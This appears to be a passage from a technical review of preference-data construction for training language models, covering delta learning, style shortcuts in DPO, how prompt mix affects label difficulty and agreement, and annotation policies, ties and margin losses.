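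Tülu-3-8B-SFT gained more from pairings with larger gaps, up to about 0.55 points, after which the gains levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fitted the same curve, with a gap in its flat part, which may explain why such different datasets gave nearly equal results. The quality of the chosen responses mattered less. The best pairing with 3B responses as the chosen ones improved the model more than training it to imitate the 72B model's responses.

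Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT on pairs of responses from the 72B model and either the 32B or the 14B model made it worse than before. Each time, DPO lowered the probability of the chosen as well as the rejected responses, which can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between their log ratios. Geng and colleagues suspect that lowering both probabilities does harm when both responses are much better than the student's own, since the student then unlearns good behaviour. That can't be the full explanation, because pairing responses from the 32B and 14B models, which are also much stronger than the student, did not push it below its starting score.

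### Why a difference between two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and a hidden list of weights, θ*, determines the correct yes-or-no answer. A model is also a list of weights, which can be pictured as an arrow in d-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between this arrow and θ*. On every input, training pushes a student model, θ₀, toward the answer of a stronger teacher, θ_c, and away from the answer of a weaker teacher, θ_r.

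The student moves towards the stronger teacher's answer where the teachers disagree, and stays the same where they agree because the two adjustments cancel. Averaged over all inputs, the update points in the direction θ_c − θ_r, with both vectors scaled to length 1. If α is the cosine of the angle between a model's vector and the true vector θ*, the update's component along θ* is α_c − α_r. This is positive whenever the stronger teacher is more accurate, even if both teachers are worse than the student.

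The rest of the update consists of the teachers' errors. Any error that both teachers share cancels in the subtraction. The remaining errors do harm at the start of training only if they line up with the student's own. The student improves if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap,

where the overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's error. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so the overlap is usually close to zero. The proof rests on this fact and does not require the teachers to share any errors. In Geng and colleagues' example, the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student.

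The improvement can be very small, however. If the errors of all three models are at right angles to one another, the student in this example can reach at most 80.2%. If training continues far beyond that point, its accuracy falls towards 57%, below that of both teachers. If the two teachers instead err in the same direction, still at right angles to the student's error, most of the error cancels and the student can reach about 87%. The proof therefore doesn't require shared errors, but they can make the gain much larger. Two models from one family, trained on similar data, probably share many errors, so the rule may work best within a family.

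A drawback of cancellation is that every difference in the two models' behaviour remains in the update, whether or not it relates to quality.

### How Olmo 3 used the rule

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI applied delta learning to its open models. For the Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses to 200,000 prompts and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The team used this method partly because a judge needs a varied pool of candidates, and few openly available models showed their reasoning. The team removed chosen responses that mentioned other developers' models or covered irrelevant topics, but left the rejected responses unfiltered because it thought a bad rejected response might make the contrast more useful.

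They tested the method on a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Training it to imitate the chosen responses lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The gains were in reasoning and code. The score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 58.8 to 66.3. The score on IFEval, which checks whether responses follow precise instructions, fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

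DPO also left the model better prepared for reinforcement learning. In single runs, the average was 71.9 when reinforcement learning directly followed imitation and 74.1 when DPO came in between.

These experiments support the claim that learning from a contrast between responses can help where imitation does harm. They don't test whether the size rule matches a judge, because Ettinger and colleagues had no judge-labelled version of the Think data. For the Instruct models, which answer directly, they combined size-labelled pairs with judge-labelled pairs from a pool and report that each kind added something to the other. This suggests that the size rule doesn't capture everything a judge can provide. Olmo 3 is not an independent replication, since Geng and several of his co-authors worked on it.

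### A style feature that predicts the label

The main challenge to this labelling rule comes from *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026). If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, a model trained on these pairs can lower its loss by learning to recognise any writing habit that distinguishes the other two.

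Take a feature such as the use of bullet points. It appears in a share p_c of the chosen responses and a share p_r of the rejected ones, and p_c is the larger. Suppose we guess the labels from this feature alone. If only one response has it, we call that response chosen, and otherwise we toss a coin. If the two models write independently, the guess is correct with probability

p_c(1 − p_r) + ½[p_c p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r)] = ½ + ½(p_c − p_r).

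The first term covers pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature, and the bracket covers pairs in which both or neither have it. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. Only the chosen response has them in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs. Both have them in 24% and neither does in 14%, and a coin toss is right in half of these 38%. The total is 56% + 19% = 75%.

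The formula also holds if the responses are not independent. The guess's accuracy exceeds 50% by half the difference between the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature and the share in which only the rejected one does. That difference always equals p_c − p_r.

Collecting more prompts does not weaken the shortcut, because every pair still comes from the same two models. Averaging over all prompts may also hide it. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points 50 percentage points more often in mathematics and 50 points less often in coding, and each subject makes up half of the data. The overall difference is then zero, but the feature still predicts the label with 75% accuracy within each subject, and a language model can easily tell mathematics from code.

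Using a judge to label the pairs weakens the shortcut even with the same two models. Suppose the judge prefers the larger model's response in 80.5% of pairs, as GPT-4o did, and ignores bullet points. About 70% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected ones will then have bullet points, so their presence predicts the label with 65% accuracy. Curci and colleagues show that, with a pool of models, bullet points don't predict the label at all if they are unrelated to the qualities the judge rewards. If better models tend to use more bullet points, some of the shortcut remains.

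A feature that predicts which response is preferred does harm only if the model learns it in place of something better. Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings, run to support delta learning, shows how strongly DPO can respond to a consistent difference in style. They meant the model to learn the headings, but the DPO loss doesn't distinguish intended differences from unintended ones.

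### Single pairs against a pool

Curci and colleagues started from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which several models wrote the responses and an LLM judge labelled them. They kept the prompts and made five new versions, each with responses from a larger and a smaller model in the same family (two pairs from Qwen3, two from OLMo 2 and one from Gemma 2). They then trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on each version and tested it on instruction-following, truthfulness and two sets of mathematics problems.

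The original data raised the average score by 4.80 points, from 38.75. The five single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average, with changes ranging from −0.88 to +0.67.

They also trained six models that were already instruction-tuned, such as Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. For all six, the original data did better than pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B on a wider set of seven benchmarks, by about 1 to 4 points. Mistral 7B gained little from any dataset, and the Gemma 2 pairs worked slightly better for it than the original data.

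During training, the models agreed with the labels about 27 percentage points more often on the single-pair data than on the original data. Benchmark scores did not rise to match, and Curci and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were learning to recognise the writer. But they treat the difference in quality as equal in both datasets, even though different models wrote the responses and some of the single pairs combined models of very unequal size. Pairs with a wide quality gap are easier to rank, and a judge's inconsistent labels on close pairs limit how often any model can agree with them. Both effects would raise accuracy on the single-pair data even if the models learned no shortcut based on style.

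Length was the most obvious difference. The chosen response was longer in about 82% of the Qwen3 pairs and 87% of the Gemma 2 pairs, compared with 55% in the original data. But length can't be the main cause of the poor results, because the chosen response was longer in slightly less than half of the OLMo 2 pairs, and these did no better than the Qwen3 pairs for OLMo2-1B-SFT.

They therefore looked at formatting. They recorded 11 features of responses to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, including bold text, numbered lists and how the final answer was marked, and trained a classifier on these features to separate chosen from rejected responses. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly selected chosen response above a randomly selected rejected one, which is 50% for random guessing. Without any information about whether the answers were correct,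 the classifier reached 83% on an OLMo 2 pair with little difference in length, and 100% on another pair.

This is good evidence that a shortcut exists in mathematics problems, but weaker evidence that the shortcut caused the poor scores, because nobody removed the formatting differences and trained again. Curci and colleagues consider doing so impractical for a large and varied dataset, where the relevant features differ by subject.

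### Adding more writers

Curci and colleagues instead tested the explanation indirectly. If the habits of particular models cause the problem, using more models should reduce it, even without a judge. They first combined the seven models from the earlier experiments, still taking the chosen responses from larger models. They then built a dataset from nine models, which they divided into three tiers by their scores on instruction-following, mathematics and coding benchmarks, and always took the chosen response from the higher tier. The table shows the change in average score on seven benchmarks.

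| Trained model | One pair (average of five) | Seven models, by size | Nine models, by tier | Original data with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

With responses from nine models, three of the four trained models did better than with responses from a single pair, but the original data still gave better results for all of them. Most of the improvement was on IFEval, where Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.11 points, though it lost 3.11 on GSM8K. On the other six benchmarks, using nine models instead of one pair improved Qwen2 1.5B and Gemma 2 2B by about 0.4 points each and made the other two worse. IFEval was also one of the benchmarks used to form the tiers, so the chosen responses came from models selected partly for following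 instructions, which may account for some of the gain. The dataset with seven models avoids this problem, and its advantage over single pairs was at most about 0.4 points. Using more models to write the responses seems to help a little, but the experiment leaves most of the gap to the judged data unexplained.

### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of benchmarks does not explain the conflict. Geng and colleagues also trained OLMo-2-7B-SFT on pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, which raised its average score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the judge-labelled OLMo 2 data. Curci and colleagues tested OLMo2-1B-SFT on instruction-following, truthfulness and two kinds of mathematics. In those four areas, the 7B model gained an average of about 6 points from the size rule and 7 from the judged data, while the 1B model's average changed by −0.14 and +4.80. The test settings differ in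 detail, but hardly enough to account for this difference.

Prompts are an unlikely explanation too. The 7B model's prompts came from the OLMo 2 preference data, and the 1B model's came from the version of that data made for the smaller model. Geng and colleagues got similar results with the Tülu 3 prompts.

The students differ in size, and one with 1 billion parameters may rely more on surface features because it can't learn the better reasoning in the chosen responses. However, the same student learned a good deal from the judged data, which counts against this explanation. The other students in the newer study were already instruction-tuned, which leaves less to gain, but this applies equally to both kinds of data.

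The choice of models that wrote the responses is a more plausible explanation for the studies' different results. Nobody has tested the pair that worked best for Geng and colleagues, with responses from Qwen 2.5 3B chosen over those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, in the setting of Curci and colleagues. In that pair, the chosen responses were shorter than the rejected ones, averaging 709 tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write) against 777. Geng and colleagues think the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Curci and colleagues discarded all responses that hit the limit. If part of the benefit in the earlier study came from learning to avoid such repetition, this filter would have removed that part.

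Some of the newer pairs may also fall in the range where the 21-pairing experiment found harm. Gemma 2 27B and 9B are both far stronger than a 1B student and fairly close to each other, much like the 72B and 32B Qwen models were for Tülu-3-8B-SFT. This cannot explain the weak results with Qwen3 4B over 0.6B, because the 0.6B model is poor and the gap between the two should be wide.

Training length could also matter. Curci and colleagues ran 1,000 updates with 128 pairs each, or 128,000 pairs in total. In their main experiments, Geng and colleagues used a similar number of pairs, between 100,000 and about 265,000, but in batches of 32, which means roughly 3,000 to 8,000 updates. With the kind of optimiser both groups used, the size of an update depends mainly on the learning rate, so at equal rates Geng and colleagues' students could move much further from their starting point. Curci and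 colleagues found that high learning rates damaged models trained on single pairs, and added lower rates to the search for these datasets. At such low rates, 1,000 updates may barely change a model, which would fit the many results close to zero. This would not explain why high rates damage models trained on single pairs, but a style shortcut might.

The comparison with the original data also changes two things at once, because the original data has more writers and uses a judge. Geng and colleagues' relabelling experiment suggests that the judge adds little when the two writers stay the same, but they tested only one student and one pair of writers.

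A decisive experiment would vary the models that write the responses separately from the labels. It would train OLMo2-1B-SFT and OLMo-2-7B-SFT on the same prompts with four datasets. Two would use responses from a single pair of models, labelled by model size in one and by a judge in the other. The other two would use responses from a pool of models, labelled by the models' general strength in one and by a judge in the other. The single pair should be Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, and the pool should have a similar average quality gap. All runs would need the same range of learning rates, both short and long training, and several seeds. If the size-labelled pair fails only with the 1B student, then whether labelling by size works depends on the student. If it succeeds with both, the problem was the pairs that Curci and colleagues chose or their training settings.

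A fifth dataset could test the style explanation directly. It would contain only mathematics problems, and a program would convert both responses to the same plain format without changing the reasoning. If single-pair training then performs as well as training on the pool, formatting caused the harm, but if it still performs worse, the cause is some other difference between the two models.

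## How does the mix of prompts change difficulty and disagreement?

The gaps calculated so far were multiples of s, the spread in quality among one model's responses to a prompt. The prompt largely determines the size of s. It also determines whether labellers can share one standard, since some requests have one right answer and others have several good ones.

The effect on the gap is easiest to calculate for questions with a right answer. If a model answers correctly with probability p, the probability that exactly one of two independent responses is correct is 2p(1 − p). It is 50% at p = 0.5, 18% at p = 0.9 and 2% at p = 0.99, and it shrinks in the same way as p approaches zero.

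Almost any two models will answer that the capital of France is Paris, so a labeller can only choose between their responses on wording. Two small models may both get Gao and colleagues' long sum wrong, so the labeller has to choose between two useless answers. In both cases, the responses are close in quality. If only one model gets the sum right, the label is clear, and a program can supply it.

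Drawing more responses helps with some prompts. Eight responses have a 57% chance of including both a right and a wrong answer at p = 0.9, but only an 8% chance at p = 0.99. Checkable prompts therefore yield fewer pairs that differ in correctness as models improve, whereas under the normal model, improving the language model left the gap unchanged. A developer who keeps reusing the same questions will collect more and more labels that compare the wording of correct answers.

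*Train at Moving Edge* (2026) describes a similar pattern in reinforcement learning on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Its selection method most often chose problems of moderate difficulty, and often skipped routine calculations that the model usually solved and problems that it rarely or never solved. This kind of training uses many scored attempts instead of labelled pairs, but it also needs some attempts to score higher than others.

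Most prompts have no answer key, so researchers use scores from a reward model or a judge. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) treats a prompt as difficult if the model's responses to it have a low average reward, and reports that such prompts contributed little to DPO training. *AIR* (2025) measures how much the scores for a prompt vary between models' responses. Models trained on low-variance prompts outperformed those trained on high-variance prompts on every benchmark tested.

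The second result is surprising because low variance means smaller gaps, and Geng and colleagues found that gains grew with the gap up to a point. *AIR* attributes the result to small, consistent differences carrying a richer signal. Another possibility is that weak models often fail completely on high-variance prompts, which produces pairs that the student already ranks correctly.

### When both responses can be right

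In the prompt "What is a transformer?", "transformer" can mean an electrical device or a type of neural network. If one response explains the device and the other the network, both can be correct, and the label depends on which meaning the labeller assumes. Two labellers who each assume a meaning at random will agree half the time, however carefully they read. The information missing from the prompt causes disagreement that looks like label noise.

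Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, measured how common such prompts are. They had GPT-4o sort 3,580 queries from five evaluation datasets into categories that could overlap. Of these queries, 2,500 came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. GPT-4o classed 76% as open-ended, 27% as closed-ended, 19% as subjective ("Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?"), 18% as incomplete ("What is the best team in the league?") and 2% as ambiguous, like the question about transformers. Three language models all classified 1,881 of the queries, just over half, as needing more context.

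The researchers then supplied that context as follow-up questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", for example, the labeller might learn that the user has hypertension. Agreement rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points between human labellers and by about 3 to 10 between LLM judges. Labellers also cited surface features such as style less often when explaining their choices. Some of the gain may come from the procedure, because people who saw the context first had to check each response against every item in it, while the others gave only an overall preference and a reason.

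If missing context were the main cause of disagreement, we would expect supplying it to raise agreement by more than a few points. The gain may be small partly because language models tend to interpret a request in the same way, as Zhang and colleagues' results on uniform candidates would suggest. If both responses explain neural networks, the ambiguity in the request doesn't affect the labels. The pairs also came from models with neighbouring ranks on Chatbot Arena's leaderboard, so the two responses in many pairs were probably close in quality even with the context supplied.

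### Prompts meant to provoke harm

Some prompts test whether a model will do something harmful, such as writing a message to trick someone's grandmother into revealing her bank password. The formula for right and wrong answers also applies to these prompts, with refusals in place of correct answers. If a model refuses 95% of the time, about 90% of its pairs contain two refusals and fewer than 10% contain one refusal and one harmful response. If it refuses only 10% of the time, 81% of the pairs contain two harmful responses, and the labeller has to decide which is less harmful.

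One refusal may be curt while another gives a reason or suggests something legitimate. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that labellers often disagreed when comparing two refusals. They also disagree about single responses. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), annotators classified the outputs of a Llama 2 chat model, and in 45 cases one saw a plain refusal and the other a "harmful refusal".

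Even a pair with one refusal and one harmful response can get either label, depending on who judges it. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with DPO separately on 14 preference datasets. The model's safety score rose from 91.8 to 93.1 with HH-RLHF, but fell to 67.3 with comparisons that Chatbot Arena released in 2023 and to 58.1 with those from 2024. The researchers suggest that Chatbot Arena's volunteers generally prefer more toxic responses. A simpler explanation is that the volunteers vote on responses to their own prompts, and someone who types a harmful request usually wants an answer.

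### Rewriting weak prompts

Developers can also improve the prompts before they collect responses. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) used an LLM judge to rate 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts for qualities such as clarity and completeness, then sampled several responses to each from Llama 3 8B and scored them with a reward model. Both the best and the worst responses scored higher for highly rated prompts than for poorly rated ones. Because both rose, this doesn't show whether better prompts widen the gap between the best and worst responses. Comparing rewards across prompts is also risky, because training a reward model on preference pairs only determines the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

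The researchers then used GPT-4o to revise prompts in a set of 32,000. The model being trained wrote two responses to each prompt, and if either scored below a threshold, GPT-4o criticised and revised the prompt, up to three times. Llama 3 8B, trained with DPO, had a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 11.9% with the original prompts and 18.8% with the revised ones. Filtering the original data by reward instead lowered the win rate to 9.0%, and only paraphrasing the prompts lowered it to 9.8%. Mistral 7B gained less, from 13.0% to 14.6%, and its scores on two other chat benchmarks fell slightly, although its win rates on them rose.

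GPT-4o must have revised at least about 70% of the prompts, because the threshold was set at about the top 30% of initial scores and both responses had to reach it. Human evaluators found that 88.4% of the revised prompts kept the original intent; the rest asked for something different. A model trained only on revised prompts also gets little practice in handling the unclear requests that users will keep sending.

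### Agreement by subject

The subject of a prompt matters as well as its wording. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,651 comparisons of long research reports written by language models. Three experts from a group of 16 labelled each pair and had to choose one report. Any two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs on average (kappa 0.428), and all three agreed on 57.8%.

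| Subject | Kappa | Agreement rate implied by kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% |

The last column assumes that each label was equally common, which is reasonable because the order of the reports was random. Lv and colleagues give a confidence interval of 0.412 to 0.444 for the overall kappa but none for individual subjects. Scaling that interval by sample size in the usual way gives about ±0.07 for a subject with 300 comparisons. The difference between law and arts is probably real if each had several hundred comparisons, but the difference between arts and daily life could easily be due to chance.

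The choice of candidates kept agreement low in every subject. The researchers removed reports with obvious errors or poor structure and used only the two best for each query, because they wanted to teach fine distinctions.

Lv and colleagues attribute the differences to law being easier to verify and arts being inherently subjective. That is plausible, but pairs closer in quality would also lower kappa. If every pair within a subject had the same quality gap and all experts shared one standard, a gap of 1.8 would produce the kappa for law and a gap of 1.4 the kappa for arts, so the difference could come entirely from the arts reports being slightly closer in quality. Asking the same experts to label some pairs again would help distinguish the two explanations. Experts with different tastes would mostly repeat their own choices, while experts guessing between close reports would contradict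 themselves about as often as they contradict each other.

The study also treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit on how well any model trained on these labels can predict them. But the final label is a majority vote, which is more reliable than a single expert's choice. If the gap between the two reports were the same in every pair, a model that always picked the better report would match the majority 92% of the time. The limit would be 71.4% only if experts agreed completely on some pairs and chose at random on the rest.

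### Where prompts come from

Malaviya and colleagues' figures suggest that real users' prompts contain many open-ended and incomplete requests. A deployed model has to handle these requests, but their labels depend heavily on what the labeller assumes. A preference dataset built from votes on forum replies can only use questions that attracted several replies and enough readers to vote on them, so it over-represents popular topics.

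When labellers write the prompts themselves, as Meta's annotators did for Llama 2, their instructions affect the mix of prompts. Those told to test a model's safety write prompts meant to provoke unsafe responses, while those told to ask for help have to invent a problem. Labellers usually don't need the answers, so their prompts probably include fewer of the long documents, half-finished code and personal details found in real requests.

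Older benchmarks supply short, complete questions whose answers can often be checked. Some of these benchmarks contain deliberate traps. FalseQA's questions have false premises, like the one about hyenas and chloroplasts, and TruthfulQA's invite common misconceptions. A trap produces an easy pair when only one of the two responses gets it wrong. Once every model in the pool answers it correctly, both responses will be right and the pair will be close.

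Synthetic prompts over-represent the kinds of prompt that the generating procedure produces most easily. Lv and colleagues built their queries from chains of linked facts and had GPT-5 rephrase many of them as research tasks. In one, the task is to find the cat breed that most likely inspired the Cheshire Cat, its common coat colours and the eye colour that goes with each. A real user might ask about the Cheshire Cat but would rarely specify the task so fully. Experts may therefore agree more often on these queries than on real ones.

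### Do some prompts train better models?

Ivison and colleagues made an early attempt to compare the effect of prompts with the effect of the models that write the responses. They trained their Tülu 2 model with DPO on slices of UltraFeedback. Three slices used responses from strong, middling or weak models, and the other six each used prompts from a single source. The scores are averages over six benchmark categories.

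| Slice of UltraFeedback | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 56.8 |
| Responses from strong models | 10,000 | 57.3 |
| Responses from middling models | 10,000 | 58.1 |
| Responses from weak models | 10,000 | 57.5 |
| TruthfulQA prompts | 811 | 56.7 |
| FalseQA prompts | 2,339 | 57.8 |
| UltraChat prompts (synthetic dialogues) | 9,929 | 58.6 |
| Evol-Instruct prompts (made more complex by a model) | 10,000 | 58.1 |
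| ShareGPT prompts (from users of ChatGPT) | 19,948 | 57.9 |
| FLAN v2 prompts (older language tasks) | 20,939 | 58.9 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 61.0 |

Scores vary by 0.8 points across the slices by model strength and by 2.2 points across those by prompt source, and the researchers concluded that prompts matter more. But the slices by model strength are all the same size, while the largest prompt slice, which has the highest score, is about 26 times the size of the smallest, which has the lowest. UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, which are almost equal in size, differ by only 0.5 points.

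The best evidence that prompts matter is the comparison between ShareGPT and FLAN v2, which are also similar in size but differ by a full point. ShareGPT prompts gave the best score for following instructions (50.3, against 48.9 for FLAN v2) and the worst for safety (87.5, against 91.3). The choice of prompts seems to affect which abilities improve, even if its effect on the average is small. The researchers say that every source came first in some category, but in their results TruthfulQA came first in none. Training on its questions even lowered the truthfulness score from 56.6 to 55.7, although that score is measured on TruthfulQA itself.

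Model strength may have had a small effect because two influences offset each other. GPT-4's average ratings ranged from 4.12 to 4.50 out of 5 for the strong models and from 2.57 to 3.63 for the weak ones. The strong models thus supplied better responses, but the responses in each pair were probably closer in quality.

In a newer comparison, *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated new responses to four sets of prompts with the same 30 models, so that the original responses wouldn't confound the effect of the prompts. They had an LLM judge label one pair per prompt, then used the pairs to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows gains in percentage points for random pairs and for pairs that one of their methods selected for a potentially wide quality gap. Language-model gains are averages over four benchmarks,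 and reward-model gains are from RewardBench 2.

| Prompt set | Prompts | Language model, random pairs | Reward model, random pairs | Language model, wide-gap pairs | Reward model, wide-gap pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 | +4.6 | +27.8 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Skywork | 80,000 | +3.3 | +22.3 | +9.5 | +26.2 |
| UltraFeedback and Skywork | 140,000 | +4.1 | +26.9 | +10.5 | +29.2 |
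| Tülu 3 | 272,000 | +5.2 | +36.0 | +11.4 | +38.3 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for language models and 2 points for reward models as noise. By that standard, for both kinds of pair, replacing UltraFeedback's prompts with those of Tülu 3 clearly improved the reward model but made no difference to the language model's average gain. For random pairs, the language model's gain on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 7.7 to 4.6 points, while its average gain on the other three benchmarks, which cover mathematics, precise instructions and truthfulness, rose from 3.6 to 5.5.

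The size of the sets confounds this comparison too. Adding Skywork's 80,000 prompts to UltraFeedback's improved neither kind of model, so more prompts don't always help. But Tülu 3 has almost twice as many prompts as the combined set, and only a run on a random 60,000 of Tülu 3's prompts would show whether its advantage comes from the number of prompts or their content.

It is easy to credit a dataset's prompts for gains that came from its responses, and Skywork is an example. With its published responses and labels, Skywork improved the reward model by 37.7 points, compared with 29.5 for the original UltraFeedback. With random pairs of new responses to the same prompts, its gain fell to 22.3 points, the lowest of the four sets, so its advantage for reward models must have come mainly from its responses and labels.

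## How do instructions, scales and ties change the labels?

Even when the prompt and both responses are fixed, the label depends on what the developer asks labellers and which answers they can give. In early 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each published descriptions of how they had collected preference pairs, and their policies were nearly opposite.

### Two early policies

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset was collected. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", because the goal was to test a training method, not to define these words. In conversations about getting help, workers chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In others, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response,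 so a developer who wants a harmless model has to reverse those labels. Choosing the more harmful response also moved the conversation towards worse responses, which Bai and colleagues consider useful for exploring bad behaviour but probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on their results in a screening test. The researchers then trained the contractors on the project, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room, according to their account quoted in *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022). Ouyang and colleagues say the resulting model reflects the preferences of their labellers and researchers, not human values in general.

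*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) uses the two developers' papers to show that they also selected annotators differently. OpenAI tended to turn away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic did not filter by agreement, though it banned a few people for very poor work. It chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and hoped that data from a diverse crowd would be as good value as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

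A 75% agreement threshold is stricter when the responses in the test pairs are closer in quality. If an applicant and a researcher both label as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, they will agree on 75% of pairs only when the quality gap is about 1.8. At a gap of 1, attentive applicants would average 61%, and a long test would reject most of them. The threshold therefore removes careless people if the pairs are easy, but favours applicants who share the researchers' tastes or were lucky if the pairs are close.

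Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their model pleased only the labellers who had produced its training data. Labellers who had produced none of that data preferred the model's responses to GPT-3's at about the same rate. But GPT-3 was much worse at following instructions, so many of these pairs were probably easy enough that people with different tastes would agree on them.

### When is a disagreement an error?

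Coyne distinguishes three roles that a developer can give to labellers. Under extension, they should label each pair as the developer's own staff would. Under evidence, their labels help establish something that doesn't depend on the staff's views, such as whether an answer is true or whether most people would find it offensive. Under authority, they represent the public, and their decision counts because of who made it, as a vote does.

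Suppose that six of ten labellers prefer the reply to "Hello! How have you been?" that disclaims feelings over the one that returns the question, and that the developer's staff would too. Under extension, the other four labellers made an error, and the developer can overrule them. If the labels are evidence about public taste, the six-to-four split is the finding, and a majority label would discard it. Under authority, the labels are votes. Majority rule usually settles a vote, but Coyne notes that fairness to a minority may call for another method.

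The ten labels are the same in all these cases. Label noise means departure from the intended standard, so nobody can count the noisy labels until the developer says whose standard is intended.

Labels can also be evidence about a fact, in which case a majority vote makes sense. At a gap of 1, a single labeller picks the better response 73% of the time, and a majority of five does so 88% of the time if the labellers err independently.

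Coyne places OpenAI's policy under extension and Anthropic's under evidence. Anthropic's placement is less certain, because a team that only wants to test a training method doesn't need a view on what its labels represent. Each policy also had a feature that doesn't fit its category. Anthropic ran a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which let the researchers' views into judgements that were supposed to be independent. OpenAI asked applicants to rate their ability to recognise sensitive speech about different groups, although a labeller who only copies the staff doesn't need that knowledge.

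Labellers can infer their role from the wording of the question. "Which best fits company policy?" suggests extension, "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" suggests evidence, and asking whether the system should be able to produce a response suggests authority. OpenAI's general instruction was to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't specify whose idea of harm applies. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain low agreement between labellers. This is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that varies only the wording.

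### Forced choice or ties

A labeller who has to choose between two responses of similar quality is often guessing. We can estimate the effect of allowing "no preference" instead by assuming that a labeller perceives the quality gap Δ with the random error of the Bradley-Terry model, and calls a tie when the perceived gap is smaller in magnitude than a threshold τ. The labeller then picks the better response with probability σ(Δ − τ) and the worse one with probability σ(−Δ − τ). The table uses τ = 0.5.

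| Quality gap | Wrong labels, forced choice | Ties, if allowed | Wrong labels among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 24% | 44% |
| 1 | 27% | 20% | 23% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3% |

A tie option removes about a quarter of the labels from the closest pairs but hardly makes the remaining labels more accurate. When two responses are almost equally good, a labeller sees a clear difference only because of random error, which favours the worse response almost as often as the better one.

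The threshold of 0.5 is plausible. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), graduate students relabeled part of HH-RLHF with a tie option and used it for 20% of their labels.

Forcing a choice also gives more influence to small biases, such as a preference for the response shown first. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, students preferred the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%. Position was probably not the reason, because the responses shown first also got higher ratings when students saw each response alone. Of those responses, 23% got the top score, compared with 16% of the others.

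The usual losses need one chosen and one rejected response, so dataset builders often discard ties. They could instead keep a tied pair and count each response as the chosen one at half weight. If d is the difference between the reward model's two scores, the loss is then −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d), which is lowest at d = 0, so training pushes the model to score the responses about equally. If annotators have to pick one, training pushes the model to score that response higher.

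### Strength of preference

*Llama 2* describes how the four grades that Meta's annotators used, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure, entered the reward model's loss as a margin m:

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m)

In the version with the larger margins, m was 3, 2, 1 or 0, from the strongest grade to the weakest. The loss is unchanged for pairs with the weakest grade. For a "significantly better" pair, the reward model has to score the chosen response well over 3 points higher before the loss becomes small. If the chosen response is ahead by 1 point, the size of the update is proportional to 1 − σ(1) = 0.27 without the margin and 1 − σ(−2) = 0.88 with it. Training therefore keeps updating the model on easy pairs whose ordinary loss would already be small, and close pairs have less relative influence. Consistent with this, Meta found that the margin improved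 accuracy on pairs with a clearer difference, and that the larger margin improved it further.

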